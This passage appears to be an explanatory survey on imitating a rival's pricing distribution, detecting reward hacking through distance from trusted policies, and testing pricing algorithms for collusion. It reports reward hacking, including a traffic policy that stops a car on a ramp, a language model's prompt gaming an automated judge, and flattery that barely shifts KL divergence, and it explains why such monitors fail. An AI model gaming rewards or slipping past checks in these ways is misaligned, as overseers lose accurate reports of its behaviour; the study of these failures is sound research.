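But the grouping is coarse, so some of the variation within a group could come from differences the learner does see, such as the exact date. The other test avoids this problem. Zhu and Chang trained two predictors of the rival's price on the same days. One received what the learner sees, and the other also received the rival's unsold rooms. Adding the unsold rooms raised accuracy from 76.91% to 95.47%, which removed about four fifths of the errors. The average probability on the correct price rose from 0.69 to 0.89. Since the rival's rule uses only the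 date, its unsold rooms and the state of the market, a perfect predictor with all three would score 100%, and the remaining 4.5% of errors must come from imperfect learning.

These tests explain why there is a limit to how well copying can work. They don't explain why the agents trained only on revenue sold too cheaply, because nobody asked those agents to predict the rival's price. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that an agent trained on revenue might go wrong even if it could see the rival's stock.

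### A bidder that cannot see its budget

The effect is much larger in a second simulation, in which an automated bidder competes for a series of advertising slots. An expert policy sees how much of the campaign's budget remains and uses this to pace its spending. The learners see the time, the quality of the slot, the competition and their own last bid, but not the budget. Real bidders normally know their budgets, so the setting is artificial. Zhu and Chang ran four versions of the market with ten random starting points each.

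| Policy | Value per step | Share of bids at 0.45 (lowest) | Share of bids at 0.95 (commonest) | L1 distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that sees the budget | 0.482 | 11.6% | 42.6% | 0 |
| Likeliest bid | 0.475 | 0.9% | 60.3% | 0.3549 |
| Sampled bid | 0.467 | 11.2% | 43.2% | 0.0130 |

The argmax policy's value per step is within 1.5% of the expert's, but it almost never makes the lowest bid and makes the most common one far too often. The distance is even larger, 0.43, when the evaluator computes it separately for each training run and averages the results. A third policy, an aggressive bidder that pursued only value, earned 0.374 and had a distance of 0.99, so its score was enough to show that it differed from the expert.

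This is a better example than the hotels of a score that looks right while the behaviour differs. It still doesn't show that the argmax policy is worse. The argmax policy earned more than the sampling policy, and whether its missing low bids matter depends on why the expert makes them. If the expert bids low to avoid running out of money, an advertiser with a strict budget should worry more about the missing bids than one who can top up the account.

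### Whether to copy the spread at all

In chess, leaving out unlikely moves often improves play. A model trained on human games can sample moves at a low *temperature*, which shifts probability towards the most likely move. *Transcendence* (2024) found that low-temperature sampling let models trained on the games of weak players outplay those players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) attributes a similar result to averaging. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is usually not a mistake. A model that favours that move plays better than the people it copied, but imitates them less accurately.

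Sometimes the spread comes from the expert's private knowledge instead, and then neither way of copying may work. Weihs and colleagues give an example with four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 to anyone who enters the right code, which a learner can find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every round. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A learner that imitates the expert picks one of the three at random and averages −2/3, when it could have learned the code and earned 1. Over many rounds, the learner opens each door as often as the expert does, so the L1 distance between their action distributions is 0.

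The hotel case lies between these two. The spread in the rival's prices comes from knowledge the learner lacks, but a wrong guess loses little revenue because neighbouring prices bring in similar amounts. A small L1 distance is therefore least reassuring where a wrong guess does the most harm.

Some agents nearly always take the most likely action even when nobody has chosen argmax. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a language model to draw 200 times from each of several stated distributions. For the six that called for a mixture, the model gave the most likely answer 98.7% of the time on average. If a hotel told such a model to post prices of 120, 140 and 160 on 20%, 60% and 20% of days, the model could post 140 nearly every day.

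The choice between argmax and sampling can also change which model looks best. *S1CogBench* (2026) compared models on psychological experiments, each with its own way of turning probabilities into choices. In one experiment, the model Nox had the highest accuracy of the open models, 32.1%, although it predicted human choices worse than a uniform guess. When every model took its most likely option, Minitaur came first with 34.3%. Evaluators should therefore report how an agent picked its actions along with its accuracy.

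### Learning the distribution and then earning revenue

Zhu and Chang call their repair Trace-Prior RL. They first train a model on traces to predict the rival's price. The training uses the logarithmic loss −ln π_M(a | o), where a is the price the rival posted and π_M(a | o) is the probability the model gave it. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so training estimates the target distribution derived above. They then freeze the model.

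In the second step, they train a pricing policy π whose reward for each day is

$$r_t=\frac{p_t\,y_t}{100}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_M(\cdot\mid o_t)\big).$$

Here p is the price, y is the number of rooms sold, and β sets how large a penalty the policy receives for departing from the predicted distribution. The penalty applies to the whole set of probabilities, whichever price the agent draws that day.

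For a decision that affects only one day, calculus gives the best policy exactly. This policy multiplies each predicted probability by exp(r/β), where r is the expected revenue at that price, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the three-price case, suppose that 120, 140 and 160 would bring in 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3 per available room.

| Penalty strength β | Share at 120 | Share at 140 | Share at 160 |
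|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.202 | 0.600 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.589 | 0.146 |
| 0.1 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.002 |

The real agent also has to consider how today's price affects later days, but the pattern is the same. A large β keeps the agent near the predicted distribution, while a small one lets it mostly pursue revenue. The right β depends on the units of the reward. If the reward were total revenue instead of revenue divided by 100 rooms, the equivalent of β = 30 would be 3,000.

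In the simulator, the results for three strengths were as follows, with each gap measured as the learner's figure minus the rival's.

| Penalty strength β | RevPAR gap | Occupancy gap | Average-rate gap | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.706 | −2.96 points | +1.19 | 0.1158 |
| 1 | −0.907 | −0.63 points | +0.09 | 0.0263 |
| 30 | +0.029 | +0.24 points | −0.39 | 0.0206 |

Most of the improvement in the price match comes from having any penalty at all. Raising the penalty from 1 to 30 reduces the distance by only 0.006, though it also closes most of the remaining revenue gap. Zhu and Chang tried adjusting β automatically, which brought no clear benefit. Adding a reward for randomness changed almost nothing, so the variety in the agent's prices comes from the learned distribution.

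They compared this penalty with a simpler bonus, β ln π_M(a | o), which rewards the agent for drawing a price that the model thinks likely. The best version they found had an L1 distance of 0.0729 and earned 2.336 less than the rival. They explain that the bonus scores only the price drawn and leaves the rest of the distribution free. A line of algebra shows a more specific problem. The average bonus, before multiplying by β, is

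$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_M(a\mid o)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_M)-H(\pi),$$

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. So the bonus contains the KL penalty plus a second penalty on randomness. In the three-price case, always posting 140 earns an average bonus of ln 0.6, or −0.51, while matching the rival's shares earns −0.95. Taken alone, the bonus favours argmax copying. Adding β times the entropy to the reward would cancel the second penalty and restore the first exactly.

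The penalty is only as reliable as the learned distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to a learned imitation of a trusted policy constrains an agent less reliably than staying close to the trusted policy itself. If the data has not ruled out an action, the imitation must give it some probability, even if the trusted policy would never take it. A deliberately cautious imitator would fix this, but it would sometimes have to ask a human for help. This is a small worry for the hotels, because there are only seven prices and plenty of data, and the model's probabilities were off by less than two percentage points on average.

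### How much the revenue step adds

In the standard market, the second step adds almost nothing. Sampling prices directly from the learned distribution, with no training on revenue, earned 107.93 per available room, against 108.06 for Trace-Prior RL, which Zhu and Chang treat as a tie.

An agent that imitated first and then trained on revenue without a penalty did far worse. It earned 96.1 and ended with an L1 distance of 0.39, so it lost most of what it had copied. The penalty evidently matters when training on revenue, but an owner who only wants the rival's pricing pattern could skip revenue training.

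The revenue step should help when the learner's interests differ from the rival's. In one test, the learner earned only the part of each price above 100, which made sales at low prices less attractive. Trace-Prior RL beat plain imitation by 0.258, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.320 to 0.836, so the difference could easily be chance. The clearest gain was 0.764 per available room, a little under 1% of revenue, in the test with 120 rooms, where the interval was above zero. With 80 or 60 rooms there was no clear difference, because plain imitation already filled most of them.

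### When a match stops being evidence

When the training reward penalises departures from the rival's price distribution, a small L1 distance from that distribution mainly shows that the training worked. If an agent trained only on revenue matched the rival's prices as closely, the match would be surprising and would suggest that the agent had found a similar strategy.

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the general problem with numbers. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an AI system with the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of the good systems and 10% of the bad ones. If the developer trains systems without using the test and then discards those that fail, Bayes' rule gives each remaining system a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains each system to pass, and every bad system needs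 only a small adjustment to do so, the chance stays near 10%. The post acknowledges that the latter figure is a judgement about how training behaves.

The post also acknowledges that the benefit shrinks when good systems are rare or the test is weak. If only 1% of systems are good and they are just twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to a strict rule against training on such tests. It argues that developers have many imperfect measures, some more useful in training and others more useful held back, and that the ones held back determine what developers can still measure after training.

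Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a practical case in which a language model had to identify defects and explain its findings. A change to its prompt raised the share of explanations accepted by an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and a separate measure showed that the precision of the defect findings had not changed.

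Testing the hotel agent on new seasons would not solve this, because the test uses the same measure as training. It would show whether the agent learned the price distribution or just memorised some days. Switching from KL divergence to L1 distance doesn't help much either, since both compare the same probabilities.

A more independent check would test whether the agent charges more when its own rooms are running out. Trace-Prior RL pulls the agent towards the price its rival is probably posting, and uses the agent's stock only as a clue to the rival's. Suppose the agent has sold nearly all its rooms early while the rival still has many. The rival's rule gives a low price, and an agent that copies it faithfully will sell its last rooms at that price. The L1 distance would still be small, even if measured only on days with few rooms left, because it compares the two hotels on the same days.

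In the simulator, the two hotels are nearly alike and probably sell at a similar pace, so this conflict may rarely arise. An evaluator could look for it by applying the rival's rule to the agent's own stock and comparing the result with the price the agent posts.

The other limit is that the reference itself may not be worth copying. If two hotels have agreed to charge 180, their traces show 180 day after day, and the learned distribution puts nearly all its probability on that price. A third hotel's agent trained with the penalty would lose reward for charging less, even on days when a lower price would fill more rooms and earn more. It would charge the cartel's price without having joined the agreement, and its L1 distance from the cartel would be close to 0. The owner has to decide before training whether the reference is worth copying, because a close match afterwards doesn't show that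 it was.

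## How well distance from a trusted policy detects reward hacking

When training has rewarded a policy for staying close to a reference policy, a small distance between the two proves little, but a large distance might still be a useful warning. An evaluator could measure how differently a finished policy acts from a trusted one, and investigate if the difference is large. These measures are of the same kind as the KL penalty on the hotel agent, but they are not used in training. Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this idea in 2022, with a benchmark called Polynomaly.

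### The car that never merges

The benchmark is based on the traffic failure mentioned earlier, in which a policy rewarded for average speed blocks a motorway on-ramp. In Pan and colleagues' version, the policy controls the acceleration of a car joining from the ramp. It observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars just ahead and behind.

Merging makes the cars already on the motorway slow down a little. Small networks learned to merge anyway, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, because the stopped car never finished its journey.

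This change in behaviour came suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues found such jumps in four of their nine reward designs. Extrapolating from smaller networks would give little warning of these jumps, so the researchers proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one.

### Comparing two policies step by step

Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes on each of five tasks. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and they left out ambiguous cases. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding true reward. In the task where a merging car was rewarded for speed, this network had a single hidden layer of four units.

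The detector works as follows. The evaluator runs the unknown policy for 5 episodes in traffic, or 32 in a simulated epidemic. At every tenth step in traffic, and at every step in the epidemic, the evaluator notes how likely the unknown policy is to take each action. The evaluator then feeds the same situation to the trusted policy and notes its probabilities too. The distance between the two sets is either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

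$$H(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2$$

for separate actions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Finally, the evaluator reduces all these distances to one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The results below are AUROC figures, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%.

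| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
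| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The mean Jensen-Shannon score is barely better than guessing on the task with the stopped car (third row) and slightly worse than guessing on the epidemic task.

The samples are also very small. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, so 88.9% means the detector ordered 24 of them correctly. Replacing one acceptable policy could change the figure a lot. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best possible F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that it flags. On the task with ten policies, all three detectors reach 0.824. Flagging all ten would give the same score, because seven are problematic.

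### What a mean can miss

The mean and the range are sensitive to different kinds of departure. Suppose an epidemic policy has a distance of 0.01 from the trusted policy on 196 of 200 days, but shuts everything down on the other four, when the distance is 0.9. Its mean distance is about 0.028, while a harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a mean of 0.05, so the harmless policy looks more suspicious by the mean. The range is 0.89 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

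This probably explains the epidemic result. The larger policies differed mainly by imposing restrictions earlier, and a few early decisions could determine how the whole episode went. But the range fails when a policy departs by the same amount at every step, because the largest and smallest distances are then equal. On a new task, an evaluator would not know which kind of departure to expect, and picking the better detector afterwards requires the labels the detector was supposed to replace.

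Language models have a similar problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can exploit an easy flaw, such as a reward for flattery, while hardly changing its overall KL divergence from the original model. A few flattering phrases make little difference to an average over thousands of words.

In a later study with far more data, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the episodes that the combined detectors flagged were hacks, and the detectors caught 81.7% of all hacks. One of the six resembles a distance from trusted behaviour. It learns how often each action follows the previous two in normal play, and flags episodes whose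 actions are unusually improbable by that measure.

These figures are better than most of Pan and colleagues' results, but the two tests are not really comparable. Shihab and colleagues judged single episodes instead of whole policies, and two of their six detectors use the true reward. One compares it with the proxy reward, and the other tracks the correlation between the two. A developer who could easily measure the true reward would have less need for a detector.

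### Small differences in action, large differences in state

The Polynomaly detector compares what two policies would do in the same situation. Unlike a distance between occupancy measures, it doesn't account for how often each policy reaches that situation.

This is why the diabetes policy studied by Laidlaw and colleagues could stay close to its reference in its actions and still harm the patient. Its proxy reward stresses the cost of insulin, so it leans towards slightly smaller doses, and it chooses a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so the shortfalls add up. (Pan and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Health risk was their proxy and cost was their true reward, so giving more insulin counted as the hack.)

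A small example from one of their proofs shows how this can happen. An agent almost always starts in a good state and can fall into a bad one that it never leaves. At each step in the good state, the reference policy takes the action that leads to the bad state 1% of the time, and the new policy takes it 2% of the time. The L1 distance between their action distributions is only 0.02, but the average time before the agent falls into the bad state drops from 100 steps to 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy spends half its time in the bad state, while the new policy spends two thirds of its time there.

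The action distance can be arbitrarily small without changing this. If the two chances are 0.1% and 0.2%, and the discount factor is 0.999, the action distance falls to 0.002 but the time is still split one third to two thirds.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that a penalty for departing from the reference policy's action distributions, if fixed in advance, will fail in some environment. In that environment the proxy looks reasonable, but a policy can gain more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty while earning less true reward than the reference policy. The result holds for KL divergence and a broad family of similar measures, at any penalty strength. In the example, the proxy rewards being in the bad state, but it agrees with the true reward in two other states, which keeps the overall correlation positive. The theorem doesn't rule out such penalties working in some environments,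 or a developer finding a suitable strength for a particular one.

Occupancy measures do allow a guarantee. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy, σ the standard deviation of each under the reference policy, and r their correlation there. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

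The χ² divergence is the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy earns more true reward than the reference and is not hacking. If r is 0.5 and the new policy has raised the proxy by one standard deviation, the guarantee holds as long as χ² is below 1.33. With r at 0.9, the limit is 5.26.

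To use this as a test, an evaluator would need to know r, which depends on the true reward. The guarantee also covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. That excludes the stopped car if no driver in the reference data waits on the ramp indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance as training penalties. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best strength of each penalty. In the tomato gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing where every tomato looks watered.

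| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action penalty (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, action penalty (χ²) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, occupancy penalty (KL) | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
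| Proxy, occupancy penalty (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The glucose column fits the theory well. The action penalties prevent the disaster but don't improve on the reference, while the occupancy penalties do almost as well as training on the true reward. In traffic, the action penalties do nearly as well as the occupancy penalties, so the choice between them matters much more in some environments than in others. All the penalties look somewhat better here than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best strength for each, which a developer normally couldn't do. For chatbots trained on single replies, the two kinds of distance are mathematically equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

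These results support using occupancy distance to constrain a policy during training. They suggest that it would also be better at detecting reward hacking in finished policies, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it on a set of labelled policies as Pan and colleagues did.

### When the better policy is also far away

Any policy that improves on the trusted one must act differently somewhere, and the trusted policies in Polynomaly had plenty of room for improvement. Distance doesn't show whether a policy has changed for better or worse, so a large value can mean either reward hacking or real improvement.

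*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested how serious this is in four gridworlds. For each gridworld, the researchers trained a safe policy in a version without the loophole, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and an "oracle" policy on the true reward. They scored each policy by its observed reward minus a weight λ times its occupancy distance from the safe policy, and checked whether any value of λ ranked the oracle first.

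Suppose the safe policy has an observed reward of 10, the oracle 14 and the hack 30, and the oracle is at a distance of 2 from the safe policy. The oracle beats the safe policy when λ is below (14 − 10)/2 = 2. If the hack is at a distance of 12, the oracle beats it when λ is above (30 − 14)/(12 − 2) = 1.6, so any weight between 1.6 and 2 works. If the hack is at a distance of only 4, the oracle beats it only when λ is above 8. The safe policy beats the oracle at those weights, so no weight works.

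Opryshko and colleagues tested two distance measures and two ways of turning learned values into actions in each of four gridworlds, giving sixteen combinations. In nine of them, no suitable penalty weight existed in any of the ten training runs. In two, both in a gridworld where a supervisor is sometimes absent, a suitable weight existed in every run. The penalty never worked in a gridworld where flipping a switch raises the observed reward for moving rocks from −1 to +10, while a diamond earns 1. This hack earns so much more reward than the intended behaviour that the gain easily outweighs the penalty.

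This test is stricter than the one Laidlaw and colleagues used. It checks whether the penalty favours the oracle over two fixed alternatives, whereas they checked whether training with the penalty produces a policy that beats the reference. In their tomato gridworld it clearly did, but in a similar gridworld Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable penalty weight in at most 30% of runs. Both results can be true, since training might find a policy better than the safe one but worse than the oracle.

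The problem is worse in states that the reference policy never visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the proxy's correlation, and reports better worst-case results than the original occupancy penalty in five environments. But in unvisited states the correlation does not constrain the true reward, so the worst case is unlimited, and a real improvement that depends on reaching those states gets no credit.

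Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no trusted policy. When the agent has an unexpected experience, the method forecasts how the policy would develop with and without learning from it. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the agent's current estimate of its future reward. The results were close to the oracle's in all seven of their environments. However, the method needs some initial data free of hacking, and it would not stop the boat that circles for power-ups if the agent had already learned to value power-ups.

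### Alarms computed from logs

Pan and colleagues ran each suspect policy in a simulator. A hospital or a payment company may not want to run an untested policy at all, and would prefer to judge it from records of the policy already in use. *Off-policy evaluation* does this by reweighting the records. If the old policy A took actions a₁, a₂ and so on in some episode, the weight of that episode for the new policy B is

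$$w=\prod_t \frac{\pi_B(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_A(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Episodes that B would be more likely than A to produce count for more. If B is twice as likely as A to take each of an episode's five actions, the episode's weight is 32. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative. Four weights of 1 give a size of 4, while weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a size of 1. When B differs greatly from A, a few episodes have nearly all the weight and the effective sample size drops sharply.

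Evaluators usually treat a collapse as a sign that the estimate is unusable. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, explores whether the collapse could reveal a hack. The experimenter trained a small language model to play Wordle with a list of 156 words and logged 2,000 games. The flawed reward gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. The true score was higher when the model solved the puzzle in fewer turns.

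Seven attempts to produce a hack by ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so the experimenter trained the model to imitate a script that exploited the flaw. One of the resulting hacked models would look like an improvement on a simple dashboard, because it solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for the starting model. But it took longer, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games. Its last column shows how often each policy chose words that the logged policy would play only through random exploration.

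| Policy | Effective sample size | Share of words from the logged policy's random floor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, no hack | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mild hack | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Severe hack | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Hack that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The effective sample size fell sharply for all three hacks, but it also fell below the preset limit of 0.05 for the better player, whose true score was about twice that of the logged policy. It stayed above the limit for the worse player, so an alarm based on it would have stopped the best policy in the test and let a bad one through.

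The last column looks more promising, since every harmless policy is at 0.05 or below and every harmful one is at 0.12 or above. But the experiment's design may have produced much of this pattern, because the script lost points for guessing words that could still be the answer, which the logged policy had learned to prefer. A hack that worked through ordinary-looking guesses might have a low share. The experimenter calls the pattern a candidate and not a detector, which seems right for a study with one random seed and one flawed reward.

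The experimenter also compared the third hack with a harmless policy whose weights varied about as much. Three of six diagnostics, including the effective sample size, separated the two perfectly across 20 subsets of the log. But every subset compared the same two policies, so this does not show that the diagnostics would separate other hacks from other harmless policies. None of the six met a stricter condition that the experimenter had set in advance, that a diagnostic should track the gap between measured and true reward more closely than it tracked distance. This result is also uncertain, because the estimate of the gap relied on the same collapsed weights.

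Effective sample size often collapses in medical studies that aren't looking for reward hacking. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated four new treatment policies on the records of 500 patients and got effective sample sizes between 1.0 and 2.1. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, had 44,894 patients but an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, when the commonly recommended minimum is 10%. An alarm triggered by effective sample sizes this low would go off for almost any new treatment policy.

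More logs from the old policy would not always help. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the new policy takes an action in a state where the old one never took it, we cannot determine from the logs what that action contributes to the reward without further assumptions.

### Why some answers need labels

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for language models that train on rewards from an automatic checker. Suppose the checker accepts some answers that are wrong in one world but correct in a second, otherwise identical world. The checker gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training leaves statistically identical records, including the model's probabilities at every stage. Any alarm that relies only on those records must go off equally often in both worlds, although only the first contains hacks.

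The distance between two policies is likewise calculated from their probabilities or visit counts, without the true reward, so it stays the same if we change which new behaviour counts as good. A trusted policy does bring in outside knowledge, because somebody has judged its behaviour acceptable, but that judgement provides little information about behaviour the policy never shows.

Moya and colleagues work around the limit by auditing some accepted answers to see whether they are correct. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on the audits reversed the trend.

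*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies a similar idea to tasks from Pan and colleagues' benchmark. A person compares a trace from the trained policy with one from the reference policy and says which is better, and this replaces the penalty for distance from the reference. The answers train a correction to the reward, which mainly lowers the value of behaviour that the original reward overrated, and the cycle repeats. An improvement and a hack may be equally far from the reference, but the person should prefer only the improvement to the reference. The method matched or beat the alternatives tested and needed far fewer comparisons. However, the preferences in these experiments came from a formula based on the true reward, so the results don't show how reliably real people would choose between two long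 records of insulin doses.

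## Forcing a price cut to test whether pricing algorithms punish it

Some markets have no trusted policy against which an evaluator can compare a pricing algorithm. Suppose two hotels use learning algorithms to set prices, and both end up charging well above the competitive price. Each algorithm might punish a price cut by the other, making the cut unprofitable. Or a cut might be profitable, but neither algorithm has learned to make one. A trace without a price cut can't distinguish between these explanations, so an experimenter can use a *forced deviation*, which means imposing a different price on one algorithm and recording how the other responds.

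Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for the first case. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, require a *reward-punishment scheme*, in which firms keep their prices high as long as the others do, and respond to a price cut with low prices that cost the firm that made it more than it gained. High prices alone don't show that firms are using such a scheme. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, some algorithms had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they could not have sustained one. They still held back output, and so raised prices, even more than the algorithms that could have sustained one.

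Calvano and colleagues also argue that high prices caused by poor learning may not last, because a firm would probably soon drop software that was missing easy profits. High prices that persist even when the algorithms learn well are therefore a bigger worry for competition authorities.

### The market and the test

Their market has two firms with similar products. Each firm's unit cost is 1, and in each period both post a price at the same time. Firm i then sells

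$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. If each firm chooses the most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.473 and earn 0.223 per period. This is the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925 and earn 0.338 from each. But if both firms charge 1.925, one of them can cut to 1.473 and earn 0.368 that period, which leaves the other with 0.118.

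The *collusion index* shows where the average price p̄ lies between these two benchmarks:

$$\text{CI}=\frac{\bar p-p^{\text{Nash}}}{p^{\text{monopoly}}-p^{\text{Nash}}}.$$

This measure is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. An average price of 1.775 is 0.302 above the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 0.452 above it, so the measure is 0.302/0.452, or about 0.67. Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits in place of prices and call the result the profit gain.

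Each firm uses the simplest form of Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table. The table has a row for every pair of prices the firms might have posted in the last period and a column for every price the firm could post now. With 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell estimates the total discounted profit from posting price p after the pair of prices s. When the firm earns π and the market moves to the pair s′, the algorithm updates one cell:

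$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\big].$$

In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The algorithms post random prices at first and gradually switch to the price with the highest estimate. Training ends when the preferred price in every row has not changed for 100,000 periods. The profit gain averaged 85% over 1,000 runs.

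The forced-deviation test then works as follows:

1. Fix both learned policies and start from the prices they have settled on.
2. For one period, make one algorithm post its static best response, the price that earns most that period against the rival's current price.
3. Let both algorithms follow their learned policies again and record their prices.
4. Compare the deviating firm's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the deviation.

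When both firms had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival responded to a price cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The firm that cut its price usually ended up 3% to 4% worse off, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Several details made this look like punishment. The deviating algorithm also posted a low price in the period after its cut, although the rival's last price was still high, as if its policy accounted for the rival's response. After a very small cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which Calvano and colleagues argue wouldn't happen if the system were just drifting back to its resting point. Across training settings, the rival's price cuts tended to be larger where profits were higher (a correlation of 0.76). When the algorithms had no memory or gave little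 weight to future profits, the profit gain was small.

*Algorithmic Collusion*, a follow-up paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, defends this reading. It separates genuine collusion from spurious collusion, where prices stay high because the algorithms have not recognised the gain from cutting them, and argues that the kind of collusion depends on how the algorithms explore. Some explore mechanically. They start with unrealistically high estimates of what every price will earn, so each price they try earns less than expected and they move on to another. In the 2020 experiments, algorithms that explored only in this way came close to monopoly profits. The follow-up classes such high prices as spurious collusion and reaffirms that algorithms with random exploration learn genuine collusion. The forced-deviation test provides a large part of the evidence for genuine collusion.

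### A price rise sets off the same response

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, with learning switched off. The pairs had an average collusion index of 0.668, and the original pattern appeared clearly. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303, to roughly the competitive price. In 1,006 pairs (98.2%), prices then returned to their earlier level or repeating cycle. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%). On average, it gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

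Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) objected in *Artificial Collusion* that Calvano and colleagues mostly reported averages over runs, which could hide many runs with a different pattern. The counts from the larger replication answer this objection, because nearly every pair individually showed the drop and the return.

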